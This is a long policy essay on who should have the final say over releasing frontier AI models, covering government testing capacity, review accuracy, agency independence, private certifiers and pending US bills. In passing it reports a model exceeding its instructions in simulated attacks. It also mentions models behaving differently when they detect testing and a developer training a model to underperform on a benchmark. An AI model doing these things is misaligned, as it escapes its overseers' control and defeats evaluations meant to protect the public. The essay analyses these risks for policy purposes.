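One government agency may have access to a model while another doesn't. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends America's critical infrastructure, still couldn't use Mythos Preview weeks after its release, according to the think tank IFP.

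CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a government technology fund raised the total to about $15 million. Britain's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, says its funding is £66 million a year. That is almost six times CAISI's funding according to Transformer, which counts the loan, and about eight times according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which does not.

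| Body | Money a year | Staff | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $15 million, including the loan | Less than a third of the UK institute's | Voluntary agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | Over 100 technical staff | Voluntary |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | Over 125 of all kinds, by the Commission's 2025 count | Legal power to demand access |
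| National Security Agency (NSA) | Secret | Secret | Voluntary, for models with strong hacking abilities |

IFP estimated in May that CAISI would need $26 million a year to run basic tests on new American and foreign models, and $84 million to carry out all its duties under the administration's AI plan. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so CAISI's $15 million would pay for about 43 people if it bought nothing else. Senior researchers would cost more, because industry pays them far more than the normal federal scale allows. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

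CAISI has nevertheless attracted some very good people, including Paul Christiano, who led work on model alignment at OpenAI, but it has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had only an acting director, who also runs its parent institute.

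### Computing power and time

A test can miss a dangerous ability because the tester stopped too early. Suppose a model succeeds in only 5% of its attempts to break into a particular network. Ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one success, and a hundred have a 99% chance. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that cheap tests may understate what models can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

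The UK institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. IFP's $84 million budget for CAISI sets aside only about $6 million for computing, which looks low given the British warning. Some American lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to another department. One candidate, the Department of Energy, already has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer.

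Evaluators also have to check how a model got its results. It may solve a problem by trying every possible answer, or fail because the question was faulty, and they may have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to find out. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. If testers check only whether it made the booking, they may miss a serious mistake along the way. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

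The government also has limited time to judge a model. Under Trump's June order, it gets up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners do. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and had planned to launch its successor in October, so a full 30-day review of each would have taken up most of the time between the two launches.

An agency would have to review models from several developers at once. If five developers each submitted a model every two months, it would have 30 reviews a year, with two or three in progress at any time. If each review occupied 15 people, the agency would need about 37 people for reviews alone, nearly all the staff CAISI could afford. Building the tests in advance would help, and IFP expects a good set to last for many years. That may be optimistic, because a test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes between them.

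### What the government knows, and what it won't publish

Intelligence agencies know some things that developers do not. They may know which groups are trying to build a weapon, what is holding them back, or which flaws in a power grid have not been fixed. This is the best argument for involving the NSA, whose director decides under the June order whether a model is a "covered frontier model".

However, the law firm Pillsbury explains that the order's classified benchmark measures only hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but could help somebody make a pathogen would not meet the threshold. IFP thinks testing for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers would require help from agencies such as the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

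The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, though another layer of review would add time.

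The NSA's threshold determines which models the government asks to see, not which of them are safe enough to release. The administration's secret testing framework might determine that, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House didn't disclose even the framework's metrics.

Publishing it might not have helped much, because there is no agreed standard to put in it. In other fields, engineers begin with a product's intended use and set a goal such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life". Ziosi and colleagues note that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models are still immature, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A tester can report that a model broke into a simulated network in three of ten attempts. Whether three is too many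 depends on how much risk the public should accept in return for the benefits, which isn't a technical question.

In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out Trump's order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt wasn't complete, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released later that month. CAISI kept testing American models internally, and officials can still use the unpublished results. But outside researchers can't point out errors in them, and the public can't tell whether a decision followed the evidence.

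### What state testers have found

The UK institute's best-known results are about hacking. Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in three of ten attempts. This showed that the model could carry out the attack, but ten attempts are too few to show how reliably. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

In September the institute reported that an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, by tampering with software the targets relied on. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's filters against hacking were switched off, so the result doesn't show how often the released product would do this. It does suggest that the underlying model was more likely than Sol to exceed its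 instructions, which a test of hacking skill alone might have missed.

State testers also find faults that developers can fix. The documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and those Anthropic published with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found. They list none from CAISI. Transformer treats this as a sign of CAISI's weakness, though CAISI's findings may have been secret, or it may have found the same faults later. The British results are good evidence that a government can find faults a developer has missed.

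No amount of testing can prove that a model is safe. If a model behaves well in 1,000 test runs, testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of such runs. If customers give it a million similar tasks a day, it could still misbehave about 3,000 times daily. The real tasks will also differ from the tests, and the model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Laboratory tests also can't show how many criminals would use the model, or whether it would help them more than it helped the people defending against them.

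### How accurate does a review have to be?

Since tests are imperfect, any review will approve some dangerous models and block some safe ones. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous, and a review blocks 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. It would block 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones.

The review prevents 40 dangerous releases but wrongly refuses 95 models, so it is worthwhile only if a dangerous release does more than about 2.4 times (95/40) as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If the review catches only 30% of dangerous models, it stops 15, and the threshold rises to 6.3 times.

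This leaves out the harm from delaying safe models. If delaying a safe model that passes does 5% as much harm as a refusal, the 855 delays add as much harm as about 43 refusals.

| | Review catches 80% | Review catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models blocked | 40 | 15 |
| Dangerous models released | 10 | 35 |
| Safe models blocked | 95 | 95 |
| How many times worse a dangerous release must be | 2.4 | 6.3 |
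| The same, counting delay | 3.4 | 9.2 |

These ratios are low compared with those for the harms that people fear most. If a dangerous model could cause $100 billion of damage and a wrongful refusal costs $1 billion, even the poor review is easily worthwhile. Neither review is worthwhile if the likely harm is a $2 billion wave of fraud.

The result also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only five of the 1,000 were dangerous, the better review would stop four of them and about 100 safe models, so a dangerous release would have to be 25 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal to justify the review. This is a reason to review only the most capable models, which are probably more often dangerous.

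### When a second opinion helps

Developers test their models and hold some back before the government reviews them, which the example so far has left out. Suppose the developer's tests are as good as the better review, so that 10 dangerous models and 855 safe ones pass. If the government repeats the same tests and gets the same results, it catches none of the 10 dangerous models and only delays the 855 safe ones.

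If the government uses different tests that are just as accurate, and their errors are unrelated to the developer's, it catches eight of the 10. But it also refuses about 86 safe models, so for the review to be worthwhile, a dangerous release now has to do about 11 times as much harm as a refusal. Even a fully independent second review therefore has to meet a higher standard than a first one, and it can add less when the developer's own checks are better.

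A government can add information by using secret intelligence about threats, comparing models from companies that don't share results with one another, or testing for dangers the developer didn't consider. Testers are less likely to find anything new if they learned their methods from the developers and use them on models the developers prepared.

A government can make a better decision than the developer without knowing more. A developer that wouldn't have to pay for all the harm a model causes may release it, when an authority that counted all the harm would refuse on the same evidence. The authority has to understand the developer's tests, which takes less skill than repeating them all, but it also has to be able to trust the results.

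### Relying on what the developer reports

In June 2026 an AI was involved in a breach of the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government relied on the AI's developer to report the breach, and received no report until September. The delay alone doesn't show that anyone hid the breach, since a developer may take weeks to notice what its own systems have done. But if officials had begun a 30-day review of the developer's next model in July, they would have finished it without knowing about the breach. Requiring developers to report incidents within days of discovering them might have prevented this, but using better testers would not have.

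The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had final responsibility for approving the Boeing 737 MAX, though it left much of the checking to Boeing employees. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down without any action by the pilots, based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, and important FAA officials didn't learn of the change. Faulty readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

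The FAA had the power to refuse the certificate, but its officials lacked a fact that people at Boeing knew, so a stronger veto would not have helped. Delegation isn't always a mistake, though. American airlines had a very good safety record for years while manufacturers did much of the certification work, and an agency that repeated every test would need almost as many engineers as the manufacturer.

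An AI agency could repeat a random sample of tests instead. If a developer misreported 20 results and the agency repeated a tenth of all the tests, it would have an 88% chance of catching at least one false result, which would discourage lying. But repeating tests wouldn't reveal a danger that the developer never tested for, or a change made after the tests, which is closer to what went wrong at Boeing. To find those, the agency would need to know whenever the developer altered the model, and have the right to question the engineers who altered it.

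### Would authority bring the capacity with it?

A supporter of government control could reply that all these weaknesses result from the government's lack of formal power. Congress has little reason to fund an office that can only advise, and talented researchers have little reason to join it. If the office had to approve every frontier model before release, its mistakes would matter to everyone, and it would attract more funding and talented staff.

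The American record since June gives this reply little support so far. The administration withdrew two models and influenced the release of a third, but in November CAISI's annual allocation was still $10 million. A House committee has approved a bill that would raise it to $20 million. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to provide that much. The White House had requested $27 million for 2027, but it prepared that request before Mythos Preview appeared.

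This isn't a fair test of the reply, though, because the power went to the commerce secretary and the NSA, not to CAISI, and five months is a short time to change a federal budget. Britain is a better reason to doubt that authority is necessary. The UK institute has no power to block a release, but its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and it has far more money and staff than CAISI because Britain's leaders wanted it to have that capacity.

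The FAA had held the power to reject an aircraft for decades and still relied on Boeing's engineers. This is a reason to doubt that legal authority is enough for a government to judge whether a model is fit for release.

If developers needed an agency's permission to release models, the agency could more easily raise money by charging them for reviews, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drug companies. Spread over 30 reviews a year, IFP's $84 million comes to $2.8 million per review, less than 1% of the cost of developing a $500 million model. An agency that depended on these fees might become reluctant to displease the companies that paid them, unless the companies owed the fees whatever it decided.

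Recruiting people would be harder. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that experts in testing can easily earn more elsewhere, and he hopes to attract them to government for limited periods. More authority might appeal to people who want their work to matter, but it would also give politicians and companies more reason to interfere. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters think this could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry. Researchers who remember how Burns lost his job may wonder whether they would lose theirs for reporting an unwelcome result. Protecting the director and staff from dismissal over their findings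 would cost almost nothing, and might help recruitment as much as a larger budget would.

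## If not the developer, who should decide: politicians, an independent agency or private certifiers?

The democratic argument for government control is that only an elected body has the right to decide how much risk the public bears, even if a developer understands that risk better. A release can endanger people who never bought the model and had no say in choosing the company's directors. An agency would also need some right to impose its judgement on everyone else, however good its testers were.

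In *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, Tucker (2020), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, gives a practical reason to take legitimacy seriously. He points out that policy in any field occasionally fails badly, and that people's acceptance of an institution's right to decide keeps the system from breaking down when that happens. If a released model helped someone kill a thousand people, a public that had accepted how the release decision was made might ask for better tests, whereas one that had never accepted it might turn against the whole industry.

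An elected president has a better claim to decide than a chief executive, but the claim is incomplete because a government answers only to its own voters. An American president who permits a model also exposes people in other countries to its risks, and they can't vote him out.

Even if elected bodies must set the limit on risk, they don't have to rule on each model, just as legislatures set speed limits without judging every driver. Congress could forbid any release that adds more than a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a disaster killing over 1,000 people, and let an agency, a certifier or the developer apply that limit to each model.

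That separation works only if different people who apply the limit reach about the same answer. Suppose one team of testers puts a model's risk at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. If the limit falls between those figures, the first team would refuse the model and the second would permit it, even though both accept the limit. The legislature's limit can still rule out the plainest cases, but when estimates differ this widely, much of the value judgement about acceptable risk stays with the people who make them.

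### Should they face re-election?

Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* (2004) asks when a decision should be made by the voters themselves, by an official who faces re-election (a "politician") or by one who doesn't (a "judge"). The term "judge" also covers many appointed civil servants. In the model, the official knows which of two actions is better, while voters have only a hunch. Some officials share the voters' aims and others don't, but all of them want to leave a legacy and like holding office.

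Suppose the voters' hunch is right 60% of the time, and 80% of officials share the voters' aims while the rest want the opposite. A politician who badly wants to stay in office does whatever voters favour, so he is right 60% of the time. A judge follows her own view and is right 80% of the time. So does a politician who cares more about his legacy, but voters can replace him afterwards if he went against their hunch. Officials with different aims go against it more often, so replacing those who do raises the chance of a right decision next time to about 83%.

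Maskin and Tirole conclude that judges should make highly technical decisions, since a politician is less likely to make the effort to find the answer. They would leave very important decisions to politicians, who are then likely to care more about the result than about re-election. A frontier release can be both highly technical and very important, in which case their advice supports both judges and politicians.

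Politicians also stop pandering if voters are likely enough to learn before the next election whether a decision was right. With AI releases, voters are more likely to learn that an approval was reckless than that a refusal was needless, and a politician can win votes by refusing if the public already fears AI.

### Can anyone tell whether the official did well?

Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), assume that appointed officials also gain from good work, because they want their peers and future employers to think them talented. A politician gains nothing from doing better than re-election requires, while an appointed official benefits from every visible improvement. Alesina and Tabellini therefore prefer appointed officials for technical tasks where ability matters more than effort, or when nobody knows whether the person in charge has the ability.

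This depends on having a measure of performance that everyone knows in advance. In their model, results reflect effort, talent and luck. If the cost of effort is half its square, the two kinds of official choose

appointed official's effort = T / (T + N)

politician's effort = 1 / √(2π(T + N))

where T is the variance of talent and N is the variance of luck or measurement error. With T = 1 and N = 1, the appointed official's effort is 0.5 and the politician's is 0.28. If results become much harder to judge, so that N = 9, effort falls to 0.1 for the appointed official and 0.13 for the politician.

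Poor measurement reduces the effort of both politicians and appointed officials, so Alesina and Tabellini don't treat it as a reason to prefer politicians. Which of them works harder also depends on how much each values the reward. But whatever those values are, the appointed official's effort falls by 80% in these formulas and the politician's by 55%. An AI agency whose work nobody could judge would therefore lose more of the advantage that made it attractive.

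An earlier version of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* lists further criteria. It favours appointed officials when time inconsistency is a problem or when small, powerful interests have a lot at stake, and politicians when the public's wishes may change or when someone has to compensate the losers. AI companies have a lot at stake, which favours officials. But public opinion about AI could shift quickly, and some workers may lose their jobs because of a release. An agency that only assesses danger can't compensate them.

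Politicians may not follow these criteria when they decide what to delegate. In a companion paper, Alesina and Tabellini argue that politicians keep control of trade policy, which attracts campaign contributions, and hand risky monetary policy to central banks, which they can blame when it goes wrong. A politician might also create an AI agency to have someone to blame, in which case the agency's existence would be poor evidence that it is the right body to decide.

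### The goal that nobody can measure

Tucker places the most demanding conditions on handing power to unelected officials. The legislature must set a goal that outsiders can monitor, and understand it well enough to explain it to voters. The officials must care more about the esteem they earn by meeting the goal than about popularity or their next job.

| Condition | Interest rates | Model releases |
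|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check whether the officials met the goal | Yes, with a target such as 2% inflation | No, because nobody has agreed on a measure of acceptable risk |
| Legislators can explain the goal to voters | Yes | Partly: "no help with biological weapons" is easy to explain, but an acceptable probability of disaster isn't |
| Officials earn esteem by meeting the goal | Yes, if their peers value it | Doubtful, because experts disagree and many of them work for developers |
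| Officials explain exceptions and announce changes of approach in advance | Yes | Often possible, but some evidence has to stay secret |
| The legislature can change or end the arrangement | Usually | Yes |

The lack of a measure is the most serious problem, because the other conditions partly depend on having one. Experts can't honour an official for meeting a goal if they disagree about whether she met it. Tucker himself thinks that committing to something vague is hardly a commitment.

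A legislature could get closer by writing narrower goals. It might bar public access to any model that completes a standard simulated attack in more than one in ten attempts, unless the developer's filters stop 99% of attempts to use that ability. Outsiders could check whether a model met this rule. But Tucker notes that critics of detailed banking rules expect banks to follow the letter of the rules and evade their purpose, and a developer could likewise train its model to do badly on that one attack. A broader standard, such as a duty to keep the public safe from serious harm, is harder to evade but leaves more to judgement. An unelected agency is therefore best suited to applying narrow rules, while there is a stronger case for leaving decisions under a broad standard to someone voters can remove.

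### Can an American agency be independent?

Even if Congress wrote a measurable goal, it would struggle to protect the agency from the president, and Sunstein doubted that it could. The main obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission because her service didn't fit his priorities, although the law allowed him to dismiss her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three. It held that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed such protections.

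The majority reasoned that an agency uses executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties, and that the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses that power on his behalf. Chief Justice Roberts counted making binding rules, ruling on individual cases and suing companies among the commission's executive powers. An agency that set release standards and refused permission to developers would clearly be making rules and ruling on cases. Congress could give its members fixed terms, but the president could still dismiss them at any time.

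The majority also argued that if one elected person controls the executive, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Roberts added that agencies protected from the president often become more subservient to Congress. An AI agency independent of the White House might end up depending on the chairs of congressional committees, whose campaigns AI companies can help to fund.

The Slaughter ruling left the Federal Reserve aside, and in a separate case on the same day the Court voted five to four to uphold its governors' protection from removal without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks that were largely free of presidential control. Justice Barrett asked in dissent, "How can history support both a categorical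 rule and a carveout?", as Talking Points Memo reported. This is the only exception so far, and another might need a similar precedent from the country's founding, which AI does not obviously have.

Congress probably couldn't avoid the problem by giving the job to the Federal Reserve. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that it is still unclear how much executive power the Federal Reserve may use while its governors keep their protection.

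The Slaughter ruling leaves some room for independent officials. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the power to sue from powers to investigate and inform, which may merely help Congress to legislate. A body that only tested models and published the results might therefore keep its protection from removal. The Court also left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. Ordinary federal judges hold office for life. An American official who blocks a release is therefore hard to protect, but Congress may be able to protect the testers who supply the evidence, and independent judges can review the decision. States and other countries can still create independent agencies under their own laws.

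### What a government could do with the power

An official whom the president can dismiss may be under pressure to use release decisions for other purposes. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that officials who partly owned AI systems would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He is arguing against state ownership, including Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to own half of the large AI companies, and he calls generally applicable regulation a more sensible alternative. But power over releases can have a similar effect. If an official blocks one of two competing models for a month, the other company can sell without that competitor, which helps it much as a subsidy would.

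The best protection against biased officials is a published test that applies to every developer, and a court that can compare how officials treated rival companies. But only a few frontier models come out each year, and they differ in many ways, so an official who dislikes a company can usually find some difference to justify treating it worse.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and so puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. A developer that wanted officials' goodwill might train its model to avoid criticising the president without being told to, and there would be no order to challenge. A statute could reduce the danger by allowing officials to consider only specific harms, such as attacks on computer networks, and by barring them from considering a model's opinions. Developers can bias a model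 too, but customers can choose a different one, while a government could pressure every developer at once.

A government might also block a model's public release and keep the model for itself. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (April 2026), Ball argues that the most capable models need to spread through the economy rather than remain under government control. He doubts that a state project could employ the foreign nationals who make up as much as half of the research staff at leading laboratories. He also rejects a licensing regime like the one for medicines, arguing that the risks are too broad for a single body and that it would concentrate too much power.

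Tucker makes a related argument that an elected executive is the last body that should control the printing of money, because it could then pay for its plans without asking the legislature for taxes. Likewise, a government with sole use of a model that could break into almost any network would gain a power that no legislature had voted to give it. The law could require that when a model's public release is blocked, the government use it only for testing and defence and report every use to the legislature. This is the weakest of these safeguards, because it would be hard to make secret agencies comply.

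A broader answer to all three objections is that the government already has some power over releases, as it showed with export controls in June 2026, and refusing to pass a law wouldn't remove that power. A statute could restrict it, if it also stopped officials from using other laws to get round the restrictions.

### Private certifiers

Ball would rather have private organisations check developers. He sets out the scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's idea of "regulatory markets". Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would cover.

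A government commission would license several competing certifiers after checking their expertise and their independence from the industry. A developer that chose to join one would have to meet its safety and security standards and undergo an audit every year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer. The protection wouldn't cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm from a developer's own use of a model. The certifier could withdraw a developer's protection, and the commission could withdraw the certifier's licence.

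Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company just because the criminal used a telephone, and he thinks AI, which has even more uses, needs similar protection from lawsuits. Competing certifiers could try different methods, and a small specialised body might understand developers better than a large agency would.

Developers' incentive to join depends on how much they expect to lose in court. If certification costs $50 million a year, a developer that expects to pay $200 million a year in damages would join, but one that expects to pay $20 million wouldn't. For the greatest disasters, the incentive is weaker than the potential damages suggest, because a developer can't lose more than it owns. Victims would also give up their claim to what it does own. Ball suggests that the protection could be limited to smaller harms, such as those with less than $500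 million of property damage. This would preserve claims after a disaster but make joining less attractive.

Ball proposes collective punishment to discourage developers from seeking out the most lenient certifier. If the commission withdraws a certifier's licence, every developer it covers loses protection. A careful company would then avoid a lax certifier, because it could lose its protection over another client's mistake.

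The threat of losing the licence works for failures that happen fairly often. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $30 million a year, and losing protection would cost it $400 million. The developer loses money on average by choosing that certifier if the chance of losing the licence exceeds 7.5% a year. If the commission acts only after a disaster, and the chance of a disaster is 2% a year, the developer still does better with the lenient certifier. Regular inspections could raise the chance of losing the licence, but the commission would then need much of the expertise it was relying on certifiers to provide.

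The small number of frontier developers makes certifiers' dependence on fees a bigger problem. A certifier with two equal clients would lose half its income by refusing to certify one of them. If one certifier covered most of the industry, the commission might not dare to withdraw its licence. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many can come from the industry. These rules would reduce conflicts of interest but not the dependence on fees.

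Ball's scheme also leaves the final decision to the developer. A certifier judges the whole company, and a developer that lost its certificate could still release a model and risk liability in court. A federal commission would probably have to answer to the president after the Slaughter ruling, although a state commission wouldn't. If government made the final decision, private certifiers could still provide it with evidence, much as Ball wants them to answer officials' questions about national security.

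### Designing the override

In Eijffinger and Hoeberichts's model, every override is equally hard. A law can improve on this by making an override easy when there is good reason for one and hard when there isn't. De Haan and colleagues' rules for central banks can all help with this. They require conditions written in advance, a published decision, and a procedure for review and appeal.

In one example from the AI version of the model, the developer is cautious (g = 1) and the government would gain 1 unit from surprise laxity. If overriding the developer has a cost of 0.07, it isn't worthwhile in an ordinary year, and expected laxity stays at 0.5. When a rare and very dangerous capability appears (v = 4), the government wants laxity of −1.25, but the developer concedes only −0.99. If the law lowers the cost to 0.01 in such an emergency, the developer goes to −1.15. If the cost were 0.01 every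 year, expected laxity would rise to about 0.8. A law that makes overriding easy only under conditions written in advance can therefore bring most of the benefit in an emergency without raising expected laxity in ordinary years.

Narrow conditions work less well for a lax developer, because they don't affect its everyday decisions. The law should therefore also cover ordinary failings, such as skipping a required test. Since no legislature can foresee every danger, the law could also allow an override, lasting only a few days, for dangers it doesn't list.

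Publishing the decision makes an override harder, because a minister has to defend it. It also shows other developers where the limit is. If the details would help attackers, the government could publish the order and the legal ground for it and show the evidence only to the reviewing judges and a committee of the legislature. Tucker's rule that officials should announce changes of approach in advance would stop them from inventing a stricter standard for a single company.

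Judicial review can deter baseless override orders much more than sound ones. Suppose judges overturn 80% of baseless orders and 10% of sound ones, and each defeat causes the government 5 units of embarrassment. The expected embarrassment is 4 units for a baseless order and 0.5 for a sound one. If judges understood so little that they overturned half of each, it would be 2.5 units for both, and review would deter sound orders as much as baseless ones. Judges therefore need access to testers who don't work for either side.

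A developer should also hear the evidence and have a chance to answer it. In the Federal Reserve case, the Supreme Court required notice and a hearing before the president could remove a governor, but accepted that an exchange of written arguments might be enough. Such an exchange could take a day or two. For a model on the developer's computers, an urgent order could take effect at once, with a hearing within days, so that the first step stays easy for the government. For open weights, which nobody can recall, the block should last until the appeal is over.

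A time limit would require officials to justify prolonging an override. An order might lapse after 14 days unless the government showed a judge new evidence or explained why its tests needed longer. Officials could still act on the first night, as they did with Fable 5, but they would find it harder to keep a model offline while they bargained over unrelated promises. A developer might try to wait out the limit by withholding information, so the countdown should pause until it provides what officials have requested.

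If models needed approval before release, granting it automatically after a deadline would make it harder for the agency to block a model by delaying its decision. But an overworked agency could then approve a dangerous model simply by missing the deadline. That risk is tolerable if the government can still order the model's withdrawal, but not if the developer is about to publish the weights.

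## Who has the last word under current laws and bills, and what do they miss?

In early December 2026, the United States had no federal law on whether the developer or the government makes the final decision to release a frontier model, though several bills were before Congress. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that rely on disclosure or audits, while the European Union and China had given officials some power over releases. One of the biggest differences between these rules is what happens when officials do nothing.

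### Laws already in force

In the EU, the developer first decides whether to release a model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to restrict access to a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

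This is an override, and the legal obstacles to using it are modest, since the Act requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". The political obstacles may be larger, because most frontier developers are American and an order to withdraw one of their models could start a dispute with the US government.

China comes closer to an approval regime. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, the service can't launch until the regulator accepts the filing. But most of the 31 risks listed in a 2024 technical standard from China's cybersecurity standards committee concern what a model says and whether it infringes people's rights. A government can therefore have a firm last word and use it mainly for purposes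 other than preventing catastrophes. The interim measures also exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

The three American state laws leave the release decision with the developer, and none of them requires permission for a release. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the state can fine them for violations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

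### Bills before Congress

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules because existing powers were adequate (Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

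The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed a similar bill in 2025, which would prohibit the release of an advanced model until it met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on 10 November, would also require a review before release but give officials a deadline. Developers would have to show the NSA a covered model before first releasing it and again before releasing a substantially modified version. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's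 recommendations before release, but could release the model without them if the government missed its deadline. The bill was in two House committees in November. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Lieu and Moran, deals with systems already in use. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and they would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) puts the fine for defying an emergency order at up to $20 million a day. A company that earned $30 million a day from a model could pay the fine and still make money. Lieu wants the House to pass the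 bill before the session ends, but in late November it was still in committee.

Two proposals share the name SAFE AI Act, and both were still outlines. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Senator Warner's version would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead model testing and would ban software meant to bypass safety controls. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released the other in November.

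In the Senate, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. As of September, the senators had published no text and hadn't settled how much power the government would have (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*).

### How an emergency order would work

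The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, describes an override in more detail than the other bills. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

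The secretary would start with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. At the hearing, the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

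The government forced Anthropic's model Fable 5 offline on 12 June. Under this procedure, if Anthropic had asked for a hearing that evening, the secretary could have taken until 12 July to decide. Courts could have reviewed the provisional order in the meantime only on constitutional grounds. Anthropic could also have applied to have the order lifted, and the secretary would have had to answer within 14 days, by 26 June. The controls actually ended on 30 June, so the bill might not have brought the model back any sooner, but it would have given Anthropic written reasons and a list of conditions for lifting the order.

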